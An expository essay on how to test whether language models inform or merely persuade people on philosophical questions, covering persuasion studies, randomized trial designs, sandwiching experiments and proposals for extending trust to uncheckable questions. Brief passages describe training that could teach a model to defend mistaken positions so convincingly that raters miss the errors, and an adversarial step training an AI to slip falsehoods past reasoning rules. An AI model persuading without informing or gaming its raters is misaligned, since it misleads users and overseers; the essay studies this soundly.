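*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) compares two abilities of language models, making arguments and assessing them. The study collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and an OpenAI model and the rest between two models. Fifteen people listened to audio versions. The five who didn't know AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, while the ten who knew did so about 34% of the time.

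Four other models and five professional annotators graded the transcripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86 for questions about the arguments. The best model's agreement with them averaged about 0.3. The models were also less consistent. They chose the debater whose arguments they scored highest as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

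De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a debater can be convincing without knowing what it is talking about. But they used different models for debating and grading, to avoid favouritism, so they didn't show that any single model could persuade people while failing to understand the debate. The sample is also small, and models have since become better at rating arguments. It is safer to conclude only that persuading people and assessing arguments are separate skills, and that a model's success at one is poor evidence about the other.

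### When a changed view is a better one

Socratic dialogue seems less likely to steer people than outright advice. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports two experiments with 5,000 participants. The experiments ran on deliberation.io, a public debate platform that Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues work on. In the first, an AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Those with extreme positions became more moderate than similar people who wrote a reflective paragraph alone, talked to an AI about their emotions, or had an AI correct their grammar.

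The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter ID. Again, people with extreme positions moderated them. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest for abortion and was concentrated among people who had started with little confidence, were easily influenced by political elites, or had little contact with the other party. Only some of the effect remained after a month.

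It is unclear whether these people now judge better. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), the registered plan for the research, listed movement from an extreme towards the middle as a main outcome. That makes sense for a study of compromise, but the middle view isn't always right. In 1800, demanding an immediate end to slavery was an extreme view in much of the world, and a dialogue that moderated it would have made people's judgement worse. Newcomb's problem hardly has a middle to move to, except being less sure.

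The dialogues did not improve the plan's other main outcome, the thoughtfulness of people's arguments, which raters scored for clarity, coherence and depth. According to the working paper, people moderated because they considered other perspectives more. This is encouraging if they had overlooked those perspectives before. But the effect was larger among people who are easily influenced by elites, as one would also expect if some of them were picking up a hint that reasonable people are moderate. Participants felt as free to make up their own minds as the comparison groups did, but the people in Krügel and colleagues' experiments didn't notice being influenced either.

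A change of view is more likely to be an improvement if the person can now state and answer the best objection to their new view, or if the order and wording of the cases affect them less than before. Lower confidence can also be an improvement if they discover they can't explain their reasons. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) measured something close to this. Chatbots that argued against people's views made those views less extreme. When the chatbot also asked questions and accepted other positions, people became more aware of the possible limits of their knowledge.

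### Tossing a coin for the model's side

It is possible to measure how much of a model's influence comes from good arguments by assigning it a side at random on questions with known answers. One person with a friend to help can do this:

1. The friend collects about 80 questions with two possible answers, such as probability puzzles or points of contract law, and keeps the answer key. They should be questions on which you start out unsure, because someone who is already 95% confident has little room to move.
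2. For each question, write down how likely you think the first answer is.
3. Toss a coin to choose a side. Ask a fresh copy of the model for the most convincing 200-word case for that side.
4. Read the case and write down a new probability.
5. At the end, open the key. Work out the average shift towards the model's side, separately for the questions where that side was right and those where it was wrong.

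Suppose you start at 50% on every question. If your opinion moves 15 points towards the model's side whether that side is right or wrong, the model persuades you without informing you. If it moves 20 points when the model is right and only 5 when it is wrong, its arguments also inform you. The table shows the probability you would end up giving the right answer, and the average squared error.

| | Model argues for the right answer | Model argues for the wrong answer | Average | Squared error |
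|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Shifts of 15 and 15 | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.273 |
| Shifts of 20 and 5 | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 0.196 |

The model that only persuades leaves you worse off than no model, because you become more confident without becoming more accurate.

In ordinary use, a model chooses its own side. Let p be the chance that it chooses the right one, R the shift towards right answers and W the shift towards wrong ones. If the shifts stay the same size, the average change in the probability you give to the right answer is

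pR − (1 − p)W

This is positive when p is greater than W / (R + W). If the shifts R and W are both 15, the model has to be right more than half the time to help you. If R is 20 and W is 5, it only has to be right more than 20% of the time. This matters in philosophy because nobody knows how often the model is right.

If you know that a coin toss decided which side the model argues, its side is no evidence about which answer is right, so any shift in your view should come from the arguments. If a friend tosses the coin secretly, the shift will also include deference to the model. The model may also argue less forcefully for wrong answers it would otherwise reject, and you could learn to spot the hedging. Its arguments would then look more informative than they are, because the model won't hedge when it is mistaken about which answer is right.

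The number of questions also limits how small a gap can be detected. If individual shifts typically vary by about 25 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of nearly 6 points even with 40 questions on each side, so a gap of 15 points would stand out but a gap of 5 would not.

Some published experiments come close to this test. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy experiment, about as many people switched to the wrong answer as to the right one, which is roughly what we would expect if the advice persuaded people without informing them. Krügel and colleagues also assigned advice at random, but nobody can divide their results into right and wrong. A version closer to philosophy could use objections whose quality is hardly in dispute. A coin flip would decide whether the model defends the worthless objection about Aunt Dahlia's belief or the serious one about her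 infallibility, and readers would rate the objection before and after the model's defence.

The same test could address a worry about training models to be better at philosophy. A company that trains a model on mathematics can reward proofs that a computer accepts, but for an essay on free will it usually has to reward whatever the judges approve of. Judges who settle for advice that "seems good enough" will reward essays on the same basis, and the model could then learn to defend mistaken positions so well that people find the mistakes harder to catch. Training on careful ratings like those in LMCA should reduce this risk, because those raters gave no credit for a confident tone, but the risk remains wherever raters can be fooled.

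Running the test before and after such training would show which skill had improved. Suppose the shift towards right answers rose from 20 points to 30, and the shift towards wrong ones from 5 to 15. The gap between the two shifts would still be 15 points, but the squared error in the example would rise from 0.196 to 0.231, and the model would have to be right a third of the time, instead of a fifth, before listening to it helped on balance. The company could still truthfully report that its model had become better at convincing people of the truth.

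## Running a trial of aided against unaided people

The coin-toss test can show whether a model's arguments inform you, but even if they do, you might have done just as well by thinking for longer on your own. To find out, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns people to judge questions with known answers, either with or without a model.

### Questions with an answer key

Three kinds of item resemble philosophical judgement and can still be scored.

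| Item | What participants do | What counts as right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | Decide whether an argument contains a mistake, and point to it | The place where the researchers put the mistake | Planted mistakes may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Expert-rated critique | Choose the stronger of two objections | The one that experts rated higher | The experts may share a blind spot |
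| Sandwiching question | Answer a question that is too hard for them but not for experts | The experts' answer | It may test knowledge more than judgement |

A philosopher can plant a flaw by taking a sound argument and breaking one step. A case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem might run: "Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking one. So people who take both boxes end up richer, on average, than people who take one." The second sentence doesn't follow, because the predictor will have left the closed box empty for most of the people who take both. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree that this step fails, so the score doesn't depend on which choice is right.

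About half of the arguments should be left intact, or someone who calls every argument flawed will get full marks. Other philosophers should try to find each flaw without knowing where it is, and check that the intact arguments don't contain unnoticed flaws. Researchers would probably have to write most of these items themselves. Cooper and colleagues mention several projects, including FindTheFlaws, a 2025 dataset of annotated errors, but these focus on subjects with uncontroversial answers, such as programming. Famous flaws in real arguments, like the contradiction in Gödel's premises, are unsuitable because the model will have read about them.

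Critiques rated by experts need less preparation. Participants could read the Aunt Dahlia argument with the worthless objection and the serious one, and choose the stronger objection. Pairs whose ratings are far apart are best, because small differences between expert ratings are mostly noise.

A sandwiching question for philosophy could be what causal decision theory recommends in an unfamiliar case. Decision theorists can agree on the answer even if they reject the theory.

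### Five arms

The trial has five arms, four of which need people. Everyone first reads an item and gives an answer. What happens next depends on the arm:

- **Unaided:** the first answer is final.
- **Extra time:** people get another ten minutes to reconsider, without the model.
- **Plain deference:** people see the model's answer without its reasons, know roughly how often it is right, and may adopt its answer or keep their own.
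- **Aided:** people get ten minutes to question the model before they answer again.
- **Machine alone:** the model answers every item with nobody involved.

A separate unaided arm is useful even though everyone gives a first answer without help, because people who know help is coming may not try as hard. The first answers let researchers check whether the arms started out equal, which they did not in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

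| If aided people do better than... | ...then |
|---|---|
| unaided people | the model and the extra ten minutes help when combined |
| people with extra time | the model adds something that more thinking doesn't |
| people who saw only the verdict | the model's reasons, or the chance to question it, add something |
| the machine alone | people add something to the model |

The first comparison isn't enough on its own, as a result from Cooper and colleagues shows. Emery Cooper re-checked most of her scores for the 52 shared LMCA critiques before seeing the other raters' scores. While re-checking, she could compare her scores with the ratings of the best AI judges. Her average distance from the group's final ratings fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077. Someone who compared only these two numbers would credit the AI with the whole improvement, but Cooper's impression was that seeing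 the AI's ratings added little to the benefit of re-checking.

This is one rater's impression, and she could not re-check the same ratings without having seen the AI's. The drop is also somewhat inflated, because the group's final ratings include her own. Still, her impression is a strong reason to include the extra-time arm. If ten minutes of re-reading gives most of the benefit, someone who wants to judge Newcomb's problem better can get most of that benefit without AI.

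The sessions should take place in person, since people in the unaided arms could open a chatbot at home. Researchers should announce in advance which comparisons they will make. They should also count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including people in the aided arm who ignored the model. If they leave those people out, the aided arm will contain only people who chose to use the model, who may differ from the rest.

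### Sandwiching and its first test

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without consulting the experts or their writings. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check it. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model that knew more than any human, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

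Bowman, Hyun and colleagues reported the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). They simplified it by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key, so no experts had to take part. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with and without an AI assistant that they could question however they liked.

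People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group, because those two had done far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories) and had beaten the model. Leaving them out makes sense for sandwiching, which assumes that participants know less than the model, but it means the results don't apply to people who are better than the model at the task, as many philosophers may be at finding flaws in arguments.

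Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and suggested a less impressive explanation for the success on exam questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before answering correctly and 5.6 before answering incorrectly. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If the gains had come from cross-examining the model, one might expect correct answers to follow more messages than incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues think people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works well when people and the model know different things, but it stops working once the model knows everything they know.

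The reanalysis doesn't prove this. People probably ask more when a question is hard, and they get hard questions wrong more often, so wrong answers could be more common with long conversations even if the conversations helped. The stories also showed no such pattern. But the strategy is simple enough that a trial should be able to distinguish it from good judgement.

### How deference can pass for judgement

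People can do better with a model's help even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones at all. Suppose that on two-option questions, unaided people are right 55% of the time and the model is right 75% of the time. Someone who accepts the model's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, gets 0.75 × 0.9 = 67.5% of the questions right by accepting correct answers and 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5% by happening to reject wrong ones. The total is 70%, 15 points better than unaided people.

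In general, let p be the share of questions the model gets right, A the share of its right answers that a person accepts, and B the share of its wrong answers that they accept. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so the person's score is

pA + (1 − p)(1 − B)

| Person | Accepts right answers (A) | Accepts wrong answers (B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nine answers in ten regardless | 90% | 90% | 70% |
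| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Knows a tenth of the answers and defers on the rest | 100% | 90% | 77.5% |
| Accepts most right answers and half of the wrong ones | 90% | 50% | 80% |

The person in the third row uses the strategy that Recchia and colleagues describe. Someone who knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest would score 55% without help. If they instead copy the model's answers to the questions they don't know, they beat the model without evaluating any of its arguments. Beating the model therefore doesn't by itself show that people judge its reasoning well. The plain deference arm controls for this, because people in it can use the same strategy. If aided people score 80% and people who saw only the verdict score 77.5%, the reasons and the conversation added 2.5 points.

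To beat the model, people have to gain more from rejecting its wrong answers than they lose from rejecting its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, they have to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject right ones, and if it is right 95% of the time, at more than 19 times the rate. As models improve, even people with good judgement will find it hard to add anything, and a trial that reports only overall scores may make them look worse than they are. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately.

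### What earlier trials found

Real results often look like the first row of the table. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. In one experiment, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI's help 69%.

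On average across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one task, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

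These experiments predate today's models, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. The effect of relative skill is more likely to last, which is a reason to include both students and professional philosophers in a philosophical trial. The same model could help one group judge better while the other merely copies its answers.

Giving people the AI's explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and suggested that a lack of feedback was the reason. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. People given both explanations and this feedback did better than the best of human or AI alone by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, though the margin of error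 included zero. People given explanations without feedback did worse than the best of human or AI alone by 0.31. Feedback might teach people which explanations to trust. But no study had randomly assigned feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

People who discuss free will with a model never learn the correct answer, so the main trial shouldn't give feedback either. A useful variation would let half of the aided group practise on items with feedback first, then test everyone on new ones.

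*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial that resembles a search for planted flaws. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a court can rule against them by default, but it should first check that the creditor's paperwork meets certain requirements. Worledge and colleagues had law students annotate 188 such cases for defects and used the majority view of three annotators as the answer key. After 80 minutes of training, another 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases. Half of these students had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the relevant passages from the file.

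Across the seven requirements, unaided students were right on average about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and aided students 94%. Aided students also took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. The trial is good evidence that the assistant helped students, but weak evidence that aided students did better than the assistant alone, because that difference was not statistically significant.

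The quotations probably made a big difference. Finding the date of somebody's last payment in 55 pages of documents takes a long time, but checking a quoted sentence takes only seconds. A model can also quote a sentence that it flags as a possible mistake in an argument, but the reader still has to work out whether it is one.

### How many people and how many questions

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between 60% right in one arm and 70% in another. They usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the significance level). The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is then

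n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 354

Having 36 people answer ten questions each wouldn't be enough, because one person's judgements aren't independent. A careful reader will tend to do well on all ten. If the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, researchers have to multiply the number of judgements they would otherwise need by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. That makes about 673 judgements, or 68 people, in each arm, and 272 people across the four arms with human participants.

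Smaller effects take many more people to detect. Telling 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 independent judgements, or around 238 people per arm. The most interesting comparisons, such as the one between aided people and those who saw only the verdict, will probably involve small differences. But the basic version is feasible. At up to 20 minutes per item, it would take about 900 hours of participants' time, whereas the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study spent nearly 1,700 hours on research alone.

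A trial samples questions as well as people, because researchers want to know whether a model helps with a kind of argument, not just with the ten arguments tested. Suppose the benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If everyone answers the same ten questions, the choice of questions alone gives the average benefit a standard error of 20 / √10, or about 6 points, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce it. With 100 questions, the standard error falls to 2 points.

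A small set also contains too few of the model's mistakes to reliably estimate how often people accept wrong answers. A model that is 75% accurate will get only two or three of ten questions wrong, so the estimate could depend on a couple of odd questions. A pool of 100 questions would include about 25 mistakes. If each person gets ten questions drawn at random from the pool, about seven people in each arm will answer each question.

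The analysis should allow for differences between questions as well as between people. Recchia and colleagues planned to do this in their first study, which drew on a pool of 192 questions. Some of their statistical models failed to produce reliable estimates, and they also reported simpler models. Each question got only about four answers, so it makes sense to plan for more. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. They weighted experiments by the variation between participants, although some experiments tested people on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15.

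### Taking the model away

As with the consistency test, a final round without the model can show whether aided people have learned anything. Four law professors at the University of Minnesota, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, ran a trial of this kind with about 100 law students, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Each student completed four tasks about an unfamiliar area of law, the restrictions that can bind later owners of personal property:

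1. Read five sources and write a memo summarising the law, in up to 75 minutes. Half of the students, chosen at random, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. Answer six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. Write a memo applying the law to a new case, in up to 60 minutes, without AI.
4. Revise that memo in 20 minutes. Everyone used Gemini.

Before the trial, the professors publicly predicted that students who used AI for the first memo would do worse on the third task because they would have engaged less with the sources. Those students did better on the third task, and their first memos were also 50–70% better than the other group's. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that their advantage on the third task disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concludes that AI helped students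 understand the law and that this understanding carried over to the third task.

The AI group's advantage could also have come from better notes. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* mentions that students could consult their first memo during the third task, so the AI group had better notes to work from. That would also produce an advantage that disappears when one controls for the quality of the notes. The multiple-choice questions are a cleaner test of understanding because students had no notes, and the reported finding on those is only that using AI did no harm. Before the final test, a philosophical trial should take away the model and everything people wrote with it.

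A critic raised a different problem in the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?*, arguing that 75 minutes was too short for students without AI to absorb the sources properly. Schwarcz replied that the sources came to 12 pages and fewer than 5,000 words, that his team had tested the time limit in advance, and that the group without AI used an average of 69.46 minutes. He concluded that they had enough time. The critic answered that the average didn't measure how long they spent reading, and Schwarcz agreed that there was no way to know. He added that the limit was deliberate, because lawyers do work under time pressure.

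The critic has the stronger argument. Students took an average of 69 minutes under a 75-minute limit, which suggests that many used almost all of their time and that some might have used more if allowed. The comparison still shows what AI does for people in a hurry. But for somebody with a free weekend to think about Newcomb's problem, the right comparison group would have twice as long and no AI.

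In the fourth task, students used Gemini to revise their memos. Weaker memos often improved, while the strongest tended to get worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made their wording less precise, though he calls this speculation. Chance may also have contributed, since memos that get a high mark partly through luck tend to get lower marks the second time, and unlucky ones tend to get higher marks. Nobody revised without AI, so the trial can't separate these explanations. Philosophers still have reason to take Schwarcz's explanation seriously, because a small change of wording can make a careful claim false.

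An experiment on simpler problems found the opposite, that using AI hurt people's performance after they lost access to it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people could use GPT-5 in a sidebar while solving 11 fraction problems, then had to solve three more without it. Another 318 people solved the same problems unaided. They also had a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the last three problems, so losing a sidebar couldn't by itself explain the difference.

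The two results may be compatible, because the law students were told to read the sources, check Gemini's summary against them and ask follow-up questions, while someone stuck on a fraction can just copy the answer. In philosophy, asking for objections to one's own argument is closer to what the law students did, and asking which box to take is closer to copying. A trial should test these two uses in separate arms, because averaging their results could hide a benefit from one and a harm from the other.

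### Teaching people to reason, or giving them a model

Universities could also improve people's judgement by teaching them to reason better. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of training with access to AI in a trial with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. Some got a short training game about causes and effects, some got access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), some got both and some got neither. Students without the training played a similar game that didn't teach reasoning. Everyone then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how a university shop could get more alumni to know about it and use it.

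Master's students scored the advice from 1 to 5, with three scoring each answer. Students who got neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged 2.09, and ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points. The training did not raise the score and may have lowered it slightly. Adding the training to ChatGPT brought no clear benefit.

Yet the training did change how students reasoned. They were more likely to explain why a proposal would work (by about half a standard deviation) and to say what would show that it didn't (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Their ideas were also more varied. ChatGPT alone did neither of these things, but it made the advice more coherent and increased the number of ideas in each answer. Raters gave lower scores to answers that explained mechanisms or named conditions for failure, and Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the scoring penalised unusual answers.

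The trial is less precise than one that assigned 1,053 students individually, because the researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, and there were only 13 classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so their answers may be similar. With about 81 students per class and a correlation of just 0.05 between classmates' answers, the earlier correction gives a multiplier of 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5, so the trial is about as precise as one with 210 independent students. An effect of 0.86 points is probably large enough to detect despite this, but smaller differences between the conditions may not be. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, although the finding that raters undervalued the training is not flattering to the product.

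The same design would suit philosophy. Researchers could teach half of the participants to separate an argument's premises from its conclusion and to look for counterexamples, then give a model to half of the trained group and half of the untrained group. If trained people accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers than untrained people did, the training would be useful even to people who have an excellent model.

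Raters who compare essays on Newcomb's problem with a model answer would reward people for reproducing the standard arguments, which language models can readily supply. A participant who found an unusual but damaging objection might get a lower mark than one who copied the standard ones. Asking participants to find a flaw planted in an argument avoids this problem, since they either find the broken step or don't. Raters could also grade participants' own objections blind on the LMCA scale.

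## Carrying trust over to questions nobody can mark

If a trial shows that people find more planted flaws after questioning a model than after thinking for longer on their own, that is a good reason to use the model to look for flaws of that kind. But someone deciding whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem needs a further reason to think the model's skill extends to a question with no answer key.

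People often trust reasoning on questions where nobody can check the answer. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives the example of the age of the universe. We take ourselves to know that it is billions of years old and didn't come into existence five minutes ago looking old, though no observation could distinguish the two. He also points out that evolution favoured people for surviving and reproducing, not for solving Newcomb's problem, yet the general reasoning ability that came with this also works on philosophy. Training an AI on checkable tasks might also produce reasoning that works on philosophy. He puts the chance that AI could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%.

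He also sees that the analogy could fail, because better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more consistent with each other. If the system started with mistaken beliefs, it could end up with beliefs that are consistent but still wrong. Several people have therefore proposed ways to transfer the skill deliberately, or to test whether it transfers.

### Carl Shulman's plan

The researcher Carl Shulman described one such plan in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. It has five steps:

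1. Write down rules of good reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other political side.
2. Have AI systems answer questions under different sets of rules, while other models check that they obey them. Anthropic already trains models to follow written principles in a similar way, a method it calls constitutional AI.
3. See which rules produce the most accurate answers to questions people can check.
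4. Train an AI to get falsehoods past the rules, and strengthen them until it fails.
5. Put the hard questions to systems that follow the surviving rules.

Shulman wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible. A rulebook long enough to contain the answer to every test question would score very well on the test but be useless for new questions.

His evidence that rules can matter this much comes from science. He says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals replicate, partly because researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. Some journals now accept or reject a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and he says these studies replicate about as well as they should. The rule improves accuracy without anyone needing to know in advance which hypotheses are true.

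He also expects such rules to help with moral questions, because people often defend moral views with bad factual or logical claims. Opponents of women's entry into certain professions, for instance, argued that women didn't want to enter them. If that had been true, keeping them out would have been pointless. An AI that consistently caught mistakes like this could improve many moral debates. It would help less with Newcomb's problem, because the two sides already agree on the facts and make few errors of logic.

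In Bentham's Bulldog's version of the plan, the systems follow different "epistemic constitutions". One might give more weight to intuitions than another does, or more weight to simplicity than to fitting the data. The constitution that does best in mathematics, science and forecasting is then used to answer the philosophical questions.

One objection is that the best methods for checkable questions may be the wrong ones for philosophy. For example, an AI might forecast better with a constitution that favors simple principles over reactions to particular cases than with one that does the reverse. With the first constitution, it might then dismiss the intuition that the smoker with the lesion has no reason to quit, because that intuition conflicts with a simple principle about choosing the act you would be gladdest to learn you had done. A forecaster is right to distrust gut reactions if they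 predict events badly. But decision theorists disagree about whether the reaction to the smoker is a similar distraction or the very thing a theory of choice has to explain, and forecasting scores can't settle that disagreement.

A second objection is that a system's starting intuitions may decide its answer. Two systems could follow the same rules and do equally well on every checkable question, yet give opposite advice on Newcomb's problem. One might start from the intuition that a choice can't matter once the boxes are full, and the other from the intuition that a rational person shouldn't predictably end up poorer.

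Bentham's Bulldog has three replies. Many human intuitions go wrong because of known biases, such as failing to grasp very large numbers, and a superintelligent AI would presumably lack these biases. We could also combine the views of several systems with good constitutions, so that their quirks cancel out. If this plan fails, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI had got the right answers.

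The first reply works where a bias explains the disagreement, as it may when the order of the trolley cases changes people's minds. It helps less with Newcomb's problem, where careful people have disagreed for decades. The second reply depends on the systems having different quirks. The third shows at most that the plan is the best available, which could still be poor. Shulman claims that reasoning under tested rules will probably be much better than the way people handle such questions now. That seems plausible, and would justify consulting such a system, but not adopting its verdict on Newcomb's problem without looking at its reasons.

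### The ladder plan

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, and developers adjust the systems until they reason somewhat better than their graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders reward skill and try to ignore whether they agree with the conclusion, although a sufficiently absurd conclusion can be evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

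The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of Derek Parfit, whose work many philosophers can see is excellent although they couldn't have written it. The contradiction in Gödel's premises also partly supports this, because people could confirm it once a program had found it.

Recognising the overall quality of a piece of work is harder. Before discussing research proposals, the AI safety researchers in TASTE agreed about them barely more often than chance. Members of the public in Kilov and colleagues' experiment showed no clear preference for professional philosophers' moral reasoning over other people's. The premise probably holds more reliably for a single step in an argument than for a whole essay or a verdict.

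Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, doubts that people can recognise success in philosophy easily enough. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compares philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were then notoriously bad at. Developers could tell at once whether a fix had worked, because anyone can spot a sixth finger, and they could collect more photographs of hands. Philosophy has no such easy check and no comparable source of extra data.

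A commenter replied that this is one case of the general problem of training an AI to be good when people can reward it only for looking good. AI could also recommend economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai answered that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. The commenter seems right that the problem is general, but a bad argument for taking one box has no noticeable effect comparable to the unemployment or inflation that a bad economic policy tends to produce.

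Mistakes could also accumulate. If each new system has an independent 90% chance of being better than the last, rather than just more impressive, the chance that ten steps in a row are all improvements is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a system chosen for being impressive is likely to favour the same quality in its successor. Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog, was also sceptical that systems can evaluate each other as well as the plan requires.

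Even a ladder without mistakes might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal follower of Kant might be exactly as skilled as an ideal utilitarian, in which case we could never choose between them by grading for skill. He replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy presumably does the same for some moral theories. The comparison is limited, though, because biologists could also test their theory against fossils and breeding experiments.

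Researchers could test the main premise on people. They could ask undergraduates to rank anonymous essays written for the study by professors, doctoral students and other undergraduates, then compare the rankings with those of a separate panel of professors. If the undergraduates could tell the doctoral students' essays from the professors', that would suggest people can judge work well above their own level. If they could only pick out the essays by other undergraduates, the ladder would soon run out of competent graders.

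### Decision theory with and without an answer key

Another approach is to test models on the questions closest to philosophy that still have correct answers. DTBench, the decision-theory part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, does this for problems like Newcomb's, in which your choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of you does. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Caspar Oesterheld. Of the 537, 407 have objectively correct answers, which a second expert checked independently. The other 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no answer key.

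Two invented questions illustrate the difference. Suppose the predictor is right only 50.02% of the time. The first question is what evidential decision theory recommends. Taking only the closed box has an expected payoff of 0.5002 × $1,000,000 = $500,200, and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.4998 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $500,800, so the theory recommends taking both. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on this answer. The second question, the attitude question, is what you should do, and they may well disagree about that.

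In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions that have correct answers, making about eight mistakes. Random guessing would get 40%. A student who wants to know what a decision theory implies in an unfamiliar case can probably rely on such a model more than on most people.

The score is very weak evidence about which theory is correct. A committed one-boxer and a two-boxer could both get all 407 questions right, just as an atheist and a Catholic could both get full marks in an exam on Aquinas. Epoch AI's data also includes how often each model's attitudes match evidential decision theory, so anyone can compare that with the scores. If models lean more towards one theory as they become more capable, the cause may be a better understanding of the problems. They may also have learned the preference from the same papers or the same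 trainers.

The results also show that skill can transfer unevenly. Fable 5 was close to perfect on DTBench, but even the best models were well below the estimated ceilings for rating arguments and for consistency. Cooper and colleagues say that models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics, because their training relies heavily on reliable feedback. So a high score on decision theory questions that have an answer key doesn't guarantee equally good judgement of arguments about decision theory, let alone good verdicts.

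### Testing models on the past

Some questions that once had no agreed answer now have one. A model given only information from before a certain date could be tested on whether it can work out what people discovered later. Shulman suggests this kind of test, called backtesting, as a check on his plan. For example, it could test whether a system that follows the chosen rules could have predicted quantum mechanics from only the data available in 1900.

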